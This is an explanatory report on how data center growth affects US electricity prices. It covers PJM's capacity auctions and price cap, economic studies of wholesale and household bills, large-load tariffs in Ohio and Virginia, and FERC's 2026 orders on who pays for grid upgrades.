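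Others besides SemiAnalysis have criticized PJM. Monitoring Analytics has argued that failures in past storms may be a poor guide to future ones, now that PJM starts plants earlier and runs the system more cautiously. In March 2025, the president of New Jersey's utility commission questioned the winter ratings of gas plants. These criticisms make some undercounting believable, but its size is less certain because SemiAnalysis shares its method only with subscribers and sells access to its energy model. An outside check would need to show how much of the 4 GW would be available in a winter like 2022.

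A modeling error doesn't rule out data centers as a cause of the higher price, because the error and a jump in forecast demand both push the price up the same curve. Counting 4 GW more supply would lower the price by a similar amount to forecasting 4 GW less demand. The SemiAnalysis estimate and the monitor's attribution therefore overlap, and adding them would count some costs twice.

Boswall and colleagues also object to paying old and new plants the same price. A price high enough to attract a new plant also goes to plants built decades ago. They argue that PJM is the only capacity market that doesn't distinguish between them. Evidence in New Jersey's investigation supports part of this complaint. Monitoring Analytics estimated that in 2025 owners spent about $149 per MW-day to keep an efficient gas plant open and about $130 for a simpler gas turbine used at peak hours. Both figures are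 well below the 2025/26 capacity price of $269.92, and these plants also earn money from selling energy.

Defenders of a single price usually argue that it encourages owners to offer their true costs. If PJM paid each seller its own offer, owners would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept, and large companies might guess better than small ones. Separate auctions for old and new plants would avoid some of this problem, but owners of existing plants could still bid strategically. The $28.92 price is also a poor baseline because it was far below what most plants cost to keep open. Some increase was probably necessary even without data centers.

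### Customers who don't pay the clearing price

PJM warns against reading the $16.4 billion as a bill that all customers pay, because the auction price doesn't affect customers whose supplier owns plants or has signed long-term contracts. A utility that needs 1,000 MW of capacity and owns 1,000 MW pays PJM for what it needs and receives the same amount for its plants. If its regulator has it pass that revenue back to customers, a higher auction price barely changes their bills. Customers still pay for the plants through regulated rates.

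This objection matters more in some states than in others. New Jersey separated power plants from its local utilities, and Lahvis and colleagues find that its customers are "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's market. The auction total overstates what customers across the region pay, but it reflects New Jersey customers' costs much more closely.

### What the price cap hides

The cap resulted from a complaint that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed in December 2024. FERC has since extended it to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. Economists who favor higher caps argue that scarcity should raise prices, so that investors build plants and customers cut their use. With the cap in place, the price can be $325 in either a small shortage or a severe one.

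When PJM reran the July auction without the price cap and floor, the price came to $554.72 per megawatt-day in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. The total would have been $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than in the actual auction. At $554.72, a household with 3 kW of peak demand would owe about $607 a year before adjustments. The cap also lowers the cost that the monitor attributes to data centers, because their demand can't push the price above it.

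In the rerun, the extra $13.3 billion bought only about 77 MW. Almost every available plant had already sold its capacity at $325, so a higher price in that auction would mostly have paid existing owners more. But PJM reran the auction using the offers owners made under the cap, and it doesn't know how they would have bid without it. The simulation also can't show whether investors would have planned more plants for later years if they had expected higher prices. PJM acknowledges that a low cap can reduce investment.

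The Brattle Group, a consulting firm that advises PJM on its demand curve, thinks the price cap should rise if building a plant costs more. It sees no good reason to raise the cap if prices are high because developers can't get permits or equipment in time, or because of a temporary shock. PJM currently has both problems, so Brattle's test doesn't give a simple answer.

### New Jersey's investigation

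In August 2025, New Jersey's legislature ordered its utility commission to find out whether the capacity market was providing reliable supply at the lowest cost. A year later, Lahvis and colleagues concluded that the market had provided enough supply in the past, at lower prices, but could not do so at the lowest cost under current conditions. PJM had reached a similar conclusion about its own market in May 2026.

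The investigators attribute the weak response from new plants partly to obstacles that a higher price doesn't remove. Developers need permits, sites and turbines, and global demand for turbines has surged. A gas plant that consultants expected to cost $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 may now cost as much as $3,000. Investors also take a risk because the auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a plant needs revenue for decades, and the data centers in the forecast may never open. Market rules could also change before a new plant starts running.

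Lahvis and colleagues suggest that longer price commitments may be necessary, an approach PJM has adopted for its planned emergency purchase of supply. They also warn that long commitments could leave existing customers paying for plants they don't need. Because they identify data centers as the main cause of the current risk of shortages, they recommend regional and state reforms that make data centers bear the costs and risks of serving them.

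## What studies find about household electricity bills

Besides capacity, a household's electricity bill covers energy, high-voltage lines, local wires and the utility's operations. A new data center can raise some of these costs while helping to pay for others. Researchers' estimates of the net effect on prices range from a small decrease to a large increase.

### Two opposing forces

New demand raises wholesale prices because grid operators have to run more expensive power plants to meet it. But it also spreads a utility's fixed costs over more sales. A power line costs about the same to own whether it is half full or nearly full, so its cost per kilowatt-hour falls as it carries more electricity.

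Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to sell 10 TWh, an average of 10 cents per kWh. A data center then adds 2 TWh of annual sales. The average price falls only if serving the data center costs the utility less than $200 million a year, or 10 cents per kWh. If it costs $100 million, the average falls to about 9.2 cents, and if it costs $400 million, the average rises to about 11.7 cents.

That cost includes any increase in the price of power for everyone else. If the extra demand raises the wholesale price by 1 cent per kWh, the utility pays $100 million more for the 10 TWh it was already buying. This uses up half of the $200 million, not counting the cost of power for the data center itself.

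Watten and colleagues argue that new demand usually passes this test. In the Northeast between 2014 and 2016, wholesale power cost around 4 cents per kWh while customers paid more than 10 cents, so a utility with spare capacity could supply another kilowatt-hour for much less than the average price. They estimate that building a gas plant would add up to 4 cents, even after a recent 60% rise in the capital cost of such plants. The total of up to 8 cents is still below the national average price of about 12 cents in those years. But this reasoning applies to modest growth on a grid that can add plants freely. They acknowledge that a large jump in demand, or limits on construction, can raise the price that existing plants receive for their output.

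Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, calculated how large the fixed part of a bill must be for new demand to lower it. In their formula, s is the share of the bill that covers fixed costs, d is the proportional increase in electricity sales, and η (eta) is the percentage increase in supply that a 1% higher wholesale price brings:

s ≥ (1 + d) / (1 + d + η)

If sales grow by 10% and η is 1, the wholesale price also rises by 10%, and bills fall only if fixed costs make up more than 52% of them. With a steeper supply curve, where η is 0.5, the threshold is 69%. Kay and colleagues estimate a threshold of 56% for the median US region and above 80% for many regions. These figures are optimistic because they exclude the cost of any new lines or other fixed equipment that data centers need. In the Northeast example, fixed costs were roughly 60% of the retail price, so wholesale prices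 could rise only a little before bills went up.

The formula also assumes that data centers pay the same average price as other customers. Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, and a data center that pays only the wholesale price contributes nothing to fixed costs.

### Average retail prices through 2024

The record up to 2024 mostly supports the fixed-cost argument. In the second half of the twentieth century, US electricity demand grew while inflation-adjusted prices fell. Between 2021 and 2024, demand grew by 1.5% a year and prices rose by 5.2% a year, slightly less than consumer prices overall. States where demand grew tended to have smaller price increases than other states.

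Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, and high prices may drive customers away, so this pattern doesn't prove that new demand lowers prices. To separate cause from effect, Watten and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that influences where companies build data centers but has no other connection to electricity prices. Their variable was the length of the interstate highways that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables often follow those highways, and companies build data centers near the cables. The researchers compared 48 states from 2015 to 2024, accounting for population, economic output and region.

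By one estimate, a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%, and a doubling lowered them by 3.5% (plausible range 1.4% to 12.1%).

That range is wide because the instrument is weak. Economists measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic and often treat values below 10 as a warning, and this one is 7.9. Watten and colleagues therefore also used a test designed for weak instruments, which still ruled out a price increase. That test can't show whether highways affect power prices in some other way. For example, a state with many highway miles may also be large and thinly populated, with longer power lines and more land for wind farms. Because the 1947 plan is fixed, the researchers also had to compare different states within a region instead of tracking each state against its own past.

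Their other estimates are much closer to zero. Without the instrument, 10% more capacity was associated with a price decrease of 0.1% or less. When they compared year-to-year changes, they found no effect, which they interpret as a sign that the savings take time to arrive. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the instrument is stronger (F = 21.6) but the estimated effect is half as large. They calculate that data center growth in those years cut the average household's price by 6%, but they use the estimate for the full decade. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 would give about 3%.

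Watten and colleagues also checked whether households subsidize commercial and industrial customers, which include data centers. Within a state, when sales to those customers were 10% higher, households paid about 1% less for the same amount of electricity. Costs at large private utilities rose more slowly than sales. Both patterns fit the fixed-cost argument, though they are correlations.

This is fairly good evidence that data centers did not raise average residential prices much before 2025, and weaker evidence that they lowered them. One utility's customers can pay more even if the state average does not rise. The data also end before the ninefold increase in PJM's capacity price took effect in June 2025. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, which utilities fund, and utilities benefit from growing demand.

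### Wholesale prices and local bills

Kay and Taylor work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which published the paper, and Reaser is at the University of California, Davis. They built a model of about 3,400 US generating units that burn coal, gas or oil, each with its own running cost. For every hour from January 2021 to September 2025, the model turns on the available units in each region, cheapest first, until they meet demand, and the last unit turned on sets the price. The researchers then subtracted the estimated demand of data centers and ran the model again.

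Kay and colleagues found that data centers had already raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average nationwide. In September 2025 the increase was about $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour, or at most 0.2 cents per kWh. The range is wide because data centers don't report how much power they use and only about two-thirds disclose their capacity, so the researchers tested four assumptions.

Wholesale payments were $34.4 billion higher over the whole period in one of the middle scenarios, including what data centers paid for their own power. About $21.8 billion covered the cost of producing more electricity, and the other $12.6 billion was extra income for plant owners above their running costs. More than half of that extra income was in regions where utilities own their plants and regulators set prices, and Kay and colleagues expect customers there to get it back eventually.

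The model covers only running costs, so it leaves out capacity prices, which account for the increase that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers. It also keeps trade between regions at its historical level and omits start-up costs and strategic bidding. The prices it produces are therefore benchmarks and can differ from what buyers paid.

Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt at the University of Southern California compared recorded prices at individual points on California's grid before and after data centers opened nearby, using similar points without data centers as a control. Congestion charges, which reflect crowded lines, rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after a point's first data center opened. Across all openings, the average increase was $1.45. Hiatt summarized the findings in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank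 that describes the university as its partner.

They also studied 55 larger price zones in four other markets, including PJM and ERCOT. Total wholesale prices there rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data center opened. The increase came from the cost of energy rather than congested transmission lines, which fits the mechanism in Kay and colleagues' model.

Household prices changed much less. When a utility's data center capacity doubled, its residential price was 0.62% higher. That is about $1 per megawatt-hour, or less than $1 a month for a typical home. The increase occurred mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Ryu and Hiatt found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of retail customers and have more ways to protect themselves against wholesale prices.

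These retail results are correlations, and Hiatt acknowledges they could overstate the effect. A fast-growing area may attract data centers and also need new lines for other reasons. The results also come from a period when most grids still had adequate reserves, so the effect could be larger on grids with smaller reserves.

Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng studied counties before and after their first data center opened. According to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), they found a small average increase in retail rates in a subset of counties, but estimating the effect of today's large clusters will take more research.

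Utilities usually set residential rates for their whole service territory, as Rutgers researchers (2026) point out in a similar comparison of ZIP codes. If a data center raises a utility's costs, households in the next county may pay the same increase. A comparison between the two counties would then show no difference, even though bills rose in both.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to isolate data centers' effect by combining their growth with differences in counties' exposure to it. They found lasting gains in employment and house prices, and a later rise in electricity prices. Watten and colleagues also find a delayed effect on electricity prices, but in their study prices fall. Both results could be true if prices rose in the counties most exposed to data centers while the rest of the state benefited from the extra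 electricity sales.

Organizations with a stake in the answer support some of this research. Google.org, the charitable arm of one of the largest data center operators, helped pay for the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a literature review from Columbia University. The findings don't always match the supporters' interests. NCEA subtitled its brief "Don't Blame the Data Centers", but the study behind it found clear increases in wholesale prices.

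### Why the results can all be right

Data centers use a larger share of the electricity in Virginia than in any other state, yet the state's residential price rose about as much as the national average between 2019 and 2024, according to Watten and colleagues. Kay and colleagues still estimate that data centers raised wholesale prices by about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%, in the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas, the largest effect in the country.

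Wholesale electricity prices can rise sharply while the average retail price hardly changes. Five dollars per megawatt-hour is only half a cent per kilowatt-hour, and Virginia's utilities could spread their network costs over much larger sales. Until mid-2025, the utility that serves much of the state also arranged its own capacity, so PJM's auctions had less effect on its customers' bills.

The same increase in demand can cost more to serve once spare capacity runs out. In the example of the $1 billion utility, the first 2 TWh may need only fuel and existing plants. The next 2 TWh may need a new gas plant and a new transmission line, which could push the cost above $200 million. A study would find falling prices if it covered the first period and rising prices if it covered the second.

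Prices in 2025 suggest that parts of the country may be making this change. Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, reported that US electricity prices rose 2.5% after inflation that year, after generally keeping pace with inflation in earlier years. Analysts told him that data centers are arriving while gas turbines, wind turbines and transformers are becoming more expensive. Rhodium Group, a research firm, adds that wind and solar costs have stopped falling and that cheap natural gas is no longer guaranteed.

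The July edition of Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) covers prices through 2025. It slightly raised the estimate of that year's price increase, to 2.6% (Utility Dive, 2026). Residential prices, not adjusted for inflation, had risen 33% since 2019, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones.

Data centers can't explain most of this increase. By Ryu and Hiatt's estimate, even three doublings of a utility's data center capacity would account for less than two percentage points of it. Between 2019 and 2025, prices rose after inflation by more than 6 cents per kWh in California and more than 4 cents in Maine, though neither state is a major site of data center growth. California's utilities spent heavily on preventing wildfires. Sales also fell in California, New York and New England, so utilities there had to spread their costs over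 fewer kilowatt-hours.

E3 found that the largest rate increases came where demand had fallen, and Berkeley Lab found a similar pattern everywhere except in PJM. The exception is consistent with PJM's capacity shortage, which makes each additional megawatt expensive.

Household bills may not yet reflect all that utilities have spent on new lines and plants, because utilities spend the money first and then ask regulators for permission to recover it from customers. Their requests for rate increases reached $18 billion in 2025, the highest in decades. Regulators approved 64% of the dollars that electric utilities requested between 2021 and 2025.

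Price forecasts depend on how many planned data centers open. Kay and colleagues project that data centers could raise wholesale prices by about 20% by 2028 in their middle scenarios and 50% in their highest. The highest scenario assumes that every planned data center opens on time and runs at full power every hour, which they call highly improbable. The middle scenarios cut the planned capacity by 40% and assume more normal use. Prices would rise further if developers built fewer solar and wind farms than planned. If a quarter of the new power plants in the forecast exist only because of data centers, the main results overstate the effect on prices by about 10% in late 2028.

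A 20% increase in wholesale electricity prices would raise a household's bill by much less than 20%, because generation is only part of the bill. Researchers at North Carolina State University and Carnegie Mellon University used a model to estimate that data centers will raise average bills by 8% nationwide through 2030 and by up to 25% in northern Virginia, according to Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025).

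### Texas in 2030

Texas hosts the second-largest group of data centers in the country, but Kay and colleagues estimate that they have added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to its wholesale prices. They think this is probably because Texas has built new supply faster than any other state. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen by 2030 if developers completed all 371 announced projects, which total 38.9 GW, including about 8 GW already in operation. The team came from Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and the US Department of Energy funded the laboratory's part.

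The researchers assigned each project to the nearest of 182 points on a simplified ERCOT grid. They assumed that each data center ran at about 90% of its capacity around the clock. The model found the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and transmission for May to October, using weather from each year between 2019 and 2023. They then compared the resulting wholesale prices with those in a version without data centers.

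To estimate the cost of new lines, the researchers used a more detailed artificial network that resembles the Texas grid but doesn't copy its real equipment. They simulated the failure of one line or transformer at a time and upgraded any equipment that data center demand would overload. The upgrades would cost $32.4 billion, or about $2.7 billion a year over 40 years at 8% interest. They divided the annual cost among customers according to their demand during the grid's highest hour in each of four summer months, a method based on the one Texas uses.

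In the base case, with 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. This adds 1.12 cents per kWh to a household's costs, and the new transmission lines add another 0.52 cents. The total is 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 on 1,000 kWh. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and that part would remain even if data centers had to pay for all their own transmission upgrades.

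The base case allows new gas plants only at sites that already have one. Some projects are far from those sites, and the lines between them have limited capacity. To test the effect of location, Zhou and colleagues added the same demand at six places, one at a time. With 5 GW at Houston and no new plants or lines, customers would go without 34.5 GWh of electricity from May to October, a tiny share of what the new sites would use. With 5 GW at Childress, a small town in northwest Texas, the shortfall would be 18,700 GWh, nearly as much as the new sites would use. Even 0.5 GW at Childress would leave a large shortfall.

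At Childress, adding plants and batteries elsewhere would cost $3.15 billion a year with 2023 weather and still leave a shortage, because the power couldn't reach the site. New plants combined with new transmission would meet the demand for $0.73 billion, and gas plants beside the data centers would do so for $0.64 billion. At the other five places, plants and batteries alone would be enough, though they often cost more than plans that included new lines. Location mainly affected whether the grid could serve the site and how much construction that would take. It had little effect on the average wholesale price, which rose by $4.1 to $4.6 per megawatt-hour in each case.

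Developers don't choose sites to minimize the cost of electricity. Kay and colleagues calculated where US data center demand would have been in 2024 and most of 2025 if sites had been chosen only to minimize running costs. Texas would have had about 49% of the demand, compared with its actual share of about 12%, while Virginia and the Carolinas would have had less than 1%, compared with an actual 39%. The calculation ignores construction costs, connection delays and the need to be near customers.

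Zhou and colleagues then added to the model the option of building gas plants beside all the Texas data centers. These plants would serve the whole grid and sell at the market price. The table compares this case with the base case and with one in which data centers pay nothing toward the new lines.

| Case (2023 weather) | Wholesale prices | New transmission | Total per kWh | Cost on 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
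| Gas plants only at existing sites | 1.12 cents | 0.52 cents | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| Gas plants also beside data centers | 0.46 cents | 0.45 cents | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
| Gas plants only at existing sites, data centers pay nothing for new lines | 1.12 cents | 0.75 cents | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |

Most of the saving in the second case comes from lower wholesale prices. The new lines still cost $28.3 billion, because the grid has to keep working when a line fails. The saving also depends on the cost of building the plants. If building them beside data centers cost 50% more than elsewhere, the modeled plan would include almost as much new transmission as in the base case.

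The estimate of 1.64 cents is uncertain, with the total ranging from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five weather years. The researchers also capped prices at $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the limit in Texas, although new plants in the model earn much of their income in a few hours above it. When they added a version of the extra payments that ERCOT makes when reserves run low, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but 2.34 to 2.89 cents with the weather of the other four years. This suggests that the base case is more likely to underestimate wholesale prices than to overestimate them.

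Many of the announced projects may never open. If developers built only a quarter of the planned capacity, the wholesale part of the estimated increase would still be 0.67 cents, down from 1.12, because even modest growth requires new plants and the price has to cover their cost.

Zhou and colleagues also leave out a benefit to households. They count the cost of new lines but hold other fixed charges constant. In their model, data centers would make up about 30% of the Texas summer peak, so under the same cost-sharing method they would also take over about $300 million of every $1 billion that customers now pay each year for existing transmission. Including this would reduce the estimated increase in household bills and might offset much of the charge for new lines.

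Other limits of the study could make its estimates too high or too low. The model doesn't cover winter, when Texas had its worst blackout, and it assumes that grid operators know future demand and weather perfectly. The model's average electricity price for the summer of 2021 was $37.5 per megawatt-hour, close to the actual $37.0, but it smoothed out short price spikes. Zhou and colleagues did not check their estimates against real household bills. Many Texans buy power on fixed-price contracts, so their electricity company would absorb a higher wholesale price until the contracts came up for renewal, when households would start to pay it.

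## Rules that decide who pays for new power supply

The same power line can add a lot or almost nothing to a household's bill, depending on how regulators divide its cost. State utility commissions and FERC each make part of that decision.

### How a utility's costs become rates

A private utility asks its state commission to approve a revenue requirement, the total it may collect from customers in a year. The total covers fuel, wages, upkeep, taxes, the gradual repayment of past investments, and a profit for investors on the part not yet repaid. The utility then divides the total among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industry.

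To divide its costs among customer classes, a utility first sorts the costs by what causes them. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, the cost of plants and lines depends largely on peak demand, and the cost of meters and billing depends on the number of customers. Each class then pays a portion of each cost based on its share of energy use, peak demand or customers.

Data centers run steadily, so they usually pay more when a utility divides costs by energy use than when it divides them by peak demand. Suppose a data center draws 1,000 MW at the utility's peak and uses 7 TWh a year, while all other customers together draw 4,000 MW at the peak and use 17.5 TWh. If the utility divides $1 billion of power plant costs by peak demand, the data center pays 20%, or $200 million. If it divides them by energy use, the data center pays about 29%, or $286 million.

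Both methods are defensible. A utility has to build enough plants to meet peak demand, which supports the first. But it often chooses plants that cost more to build and less to run because it expects to use them for many hours, and customers with steady demand benefit most from that choice, which supports the second. Most commissions combine the two methods, and a small change in the mixture can shift tens of millions of dollars in costs from one customer class to another.

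### Where a cost shift can enter

A cost shift occurs when one group of customers pays a cost that another group caused. It can happen even if a data center opens on time and pays the standard rate, because utilities usually add the cost of a grid upgrade to the cost of the whole network and charge everyone the average.

Suppose a network costs $480 million a year and its customers have a combined peak of 5,000 MW, so they pay $96 a year for each kilowatt. A 1,000 MW data center then needs upgrades that cost $120 million a year, which raises the network's annual cost to $600 million. If the data center uses all the power it asked for, the average rises to $100 per kilowatt. The data center pays $100 million a year, $20 million less than its upgrades cost, and other customers pay the difference.

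The usual argument for sharing upgrade costs is that a grid serves everyone on it. A line built for a data center may make the supply more reliable for a nearby town, or replace equipment that was already due to be replaced. Utilities also haven't usually charged new factories or suburbs for every upgrade they required. The argument is weaker when a single customer needs a large line that nobody else would have needed for decades.

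A discounted contract can also shift costs. Many states let utilities negotiate individual prices with very large customers, often in confidence. A discount can still help other customers if the price covers all the costs the large customer adds and part of the utility's fixed costs. If serving a site adds $90 million a year to the utility's costs and the contract brings in $70 million, the utility has to recover $20 million from other customers or from its shareholders. Outsiders can't tell whether a contract shifts costs without knowing both the added cost and the contract revenue.

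The largest risk is that utilities build plants and lines for demand that never arrives. Once a commission has approved a plant as a reasonable investment, the utility can normally charge customers for it for decades, whether or not the expected data center opens. Utilities earn a profit on what they invest, so they have less reason than their customers to doubt an optimistic demand forecast.

One response is to keep new plants in a separate company. In November 2026, FERC allowed NiSource Generation Company to sell power to its sister company, the utility NIPSCO in northern Indiana, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. Their parent created the generation company so that NIPSCO could serve large loads while protecting its existing customers. Those customers could still pay if NIPSCO had to buy power that its data centers no longer needed, so the protection depends on the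 contracts between the two companies.

### What a large-load tariff does

A tariff is a utility's approved list of prices and terms. Large-load tariffs set special terms for very big customers, mainly to make them pay for capacity they reserve but don't use. The central term is a minimum payment, usually based on a percentage of the demand in the customer's contract.

The table continues the example of the $600 million network. The data center has a contract for 1,000 MW at $100 per kilowatt but uses only 400 MW. The example assumes that the data center's rate stays fixed and that the commission lets the utility collect any shortfall from its other customers.

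| Case | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Their increase from $480 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 1,000 MW | $100 million | $500 million | $20 million |
| Uses 400 MW, no minimum | $40 million | $560 million | $80 million |
| Uses 400 MW, 85% minimum | $85 million | $515 million | $35 million |

If a million households pay half of the other customers' share, each household's bill rises by $40 a year without the minimum and $17.50 with it. Even a 100% minimum would leave a $10 increase, because the $100 rate is an average that doesn't cover the full cost of the upgrades. To eliminate that $10, the utility would have to charge the data center directly for the equipment it needs.

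An 85% minimum would also affect many data centers that open as planned. PJM's staff assumed that a typical site uses 70% of the capacity it requests, so such a site would pay for 15% of its requested capacity without using it. This gives developers a reason to request less, which makes utilities' forecasts more accurate.

A minimum payment protects other customers only while the contract lasts. If a utility recovers the cost of a $1 billion line in equal amounts over 40 years, $700 million is still outstanding when a 12-year contract ends. Other customers may be able to use the line by then, but in a remote area there may be few of them. Longer contracts reduce this risk, but developers resist them because they can't be sure how much computing they will need in 15 years.

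Utilities can use exit fees and collateral in case a customer leaves early or can't pay. If the data center in the example closes after five years of a 12-year contract, it has seven minimum payments of $85 million left, or $595 million. An exit fee might require it to pay part or all of that sum. But developers often set up a separate company for each site, and that company may have few assets if the project fails. Collateral, such as a bank guarantee, provides money even then. A guarantee worth two years of minimum payments would cover only $170 million of the $595 million, so the amount of collateral matters as much as the size of the fee.

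Some tariffs also put data centers in their own customer class. This stops the utility from averaging their costs with those of factories and makes it easier for a commission to see whether data centers pay their share. The new class doesn't lower anyone's bill by itself, because the commission still has to choose a formula for dividing costs between classes.

### The tariffs in Ohio and Virginia

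In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. New data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the demand in their contracts, even if they use less. The contracts last up to 12 years, including up to four years for demand to build up. Developers must show that they are financially sound, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

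After the tariff took effect, the data center requests on AEP Ohio's list fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop is the clearest sign so far that such terms discourage speculative projects, although some developers may have moved real projects elsewhere.

AEP Ohio owns wires but not power plants, so the minimum payment in its data center tariff covers only the cost of delivering power. Customers buy the power itself through PJM's market, and the tariff does nothing about data centers' effect on PJM's capacity price.

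Virginia's commission approved a broader tariff in November 2025 for Dominion, the state's largest utility, which owns power plants as well as wires. From January 2027, a new rate class covers customers with demand of at least 25 MW and a high load factor. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and at least 60% for generation. A site that contracted for 1,000 MW but used only 400 MW would pay for 850 MW of transmission and distribution and 600 MW of generation.

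The lower minimum for generation puts other customers at greater risk of paying for unused supply if a data center uses less power than it promised. The lower minimum is partly justified because Dominion can sell spare power in PJM's market or use it to serve someone else, while an underused line to one campus has few other uses. That justification is weaker if many data centers reduce their plans at once, since market prices would probably fall just as Dominion had power to sell.

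### Costs that reach other utilities

A state tariff protects the retail customers of one utility. Transmission costs often fall on other customers too, because several utilities and cooperatives may share a network. Suppose a cooperative accounts for 1,000 MW of the demand on the network in the example above. If the data center doesn't open and the network's owner raises transmission charges, the cooperative pays more. The owner may have collected minimum payments from the developer, but the cooperative benefits only if the owner subtracts those payments from the cost it charges everyone on the network.

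FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), its June order to PJM, cites an objection from Buckeye Power, an Ohio supplier to cooperatives, that retail tariffs don't protect other buyers of transmission from the cost of unused lines. Kansas's commission made a similar point to FERC about its own large-load rate plan, which requires minimum payments toward transmission but can't protect Kansas customers from the cost when a region builds lines for data centers elsewhere that never open.

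Some utilities have addressed part of the problem with individual contracts called transmission security agreements. According to *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, FERC approved one between the Philadelphia utility PECO and Amazon in November 2025, and five between Commonwealth Edison in Illinois and data center developers in March 2026. These agreements generally include a committed payment, a charge for any shortfall, a termination fee and financial security. The security is often based on the expected cost of serving the site for 10 years, compared with two years in the example above.

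Judy Chang, a FERC commissioner, cautioned that agreements negotiated one at a time may not be enough to protect customers. Developers and utilities can leave out terms that neither of them needs, and the network's other users don't take part in the negotiations.

### FERC's orders of June 2026

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. His proposal called for standard procedures and would have made large loads pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. He asked for a final decision by April 30, 2026, according to the *FERC Docket Tracker* (2026) from ACEG, a coalition that promotes new transmission lines. In April, FERC announced that it would act by June.

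On June 18, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates instead of one national rule. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that this was less than the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Each operator had to show that its existing rules were fair without special terms for large electricity users, or propose changes. According to RMI, an energy research group, the orders don't apply to utilities outside the six regions, though FERC encouraged them to respond too. The orders therefore don't cover much of the Southeast and the West, where many data centers are under construction.

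FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules appeared unfair because they didn't do enough to prevent cost shifts. It suggested that PJM publish the planned upgrades for large loads, with estimated costs, in one searchable place. It also suggested that anyone requesting transmission service for a large load sign a cost recovery agreement, which guarantees a minimum contribution even if the data center uses less power than planned or never opens. The minimum would depend on the megawatts requested, and the signer would have to post security.

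The utility or other company that supplies the data center would normally sign the agreement, because it is PJM's transmission customer. It would need its own contract with the data center to recover the money. FERC didn't require agreements with data centers themselves, but it asked whether a direct agreement that gave equal protection could replace one with the supplier. FERC also expects grid owners to subtract the payments from what they charge everyone else, which would solve the cooperative's problem in the example.

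FERC did not change the existing methods for sharing the cost of regional upgrades. Consumer advocates from five states objected to this in July, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). In the example, a cost recovery agreement would reduce the $80 million that other customers lose when the data center uses 400 MW, but not the $20 million they lose when it uses all 1,000 MW. The advocates object to the second kind of loss.

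The grid operators could ask for up to 90 more days, and PJM did. In its request, PJM promised new services for flexible large loads and better studies of power plants that serve nearby data centers, according to FERC (2026). The main filings arrived on November 16. Howland reported that PJM's filing centered on the joint one-year review of large loads and power plants, while other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency. Other parties have 30 days to comment, until mid-December. FERC could still accept, change or reject any of the proposals.

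### Why federal and state powers collide

Under the Federal Power Act, states control retail sales, and a data center is usually a retail customer. But the lines it needs and its effect on the capacity price are mostly federal matters.

In June, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid companies study transmission service for large loads, because those studies determine which upgrades are included in federal transmission rates. It left states to decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell power to a data center, and where a developer may build.

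Neither FERC nor a state commission can make a data center pay all the costs it causes. FERC can decide what a utility owes for transmission or capacity, but not what the utility charges the data center. State commissions set that charge, but federal law generally requires them to let the utility recover costs that FERC has approved. If a commission can't tell which of those costs come from data centers, it has little basis for assigning the costs to them. The chair of Iowa's commission told a meeting of federal and state regulators in February 2026 that states "can't assign the cost to the causer" if they can't see what is driving it. That is the main reason FERC wants PJM to publish the upgrades.

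In October, FERC used the same boundary to reject most of a separate PJM plan for large loads, including rules for cutting their power in a shortage. FERC objected that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). But it accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, according to Troutman Energy Report. PJM will need both to assign costs to data centers.

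### PJM's emergency purchase

The sharpest conflict has been over PJM's plan to buy extra capacity after its auctions did not secure enough. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction in which data center developers would contract for new power supplies. Utility Dive reported that PJM's board instead proposed that utilities and other suppliers pay. PJM has no authority over retail prices, so charging the companies it already deals with was easier.

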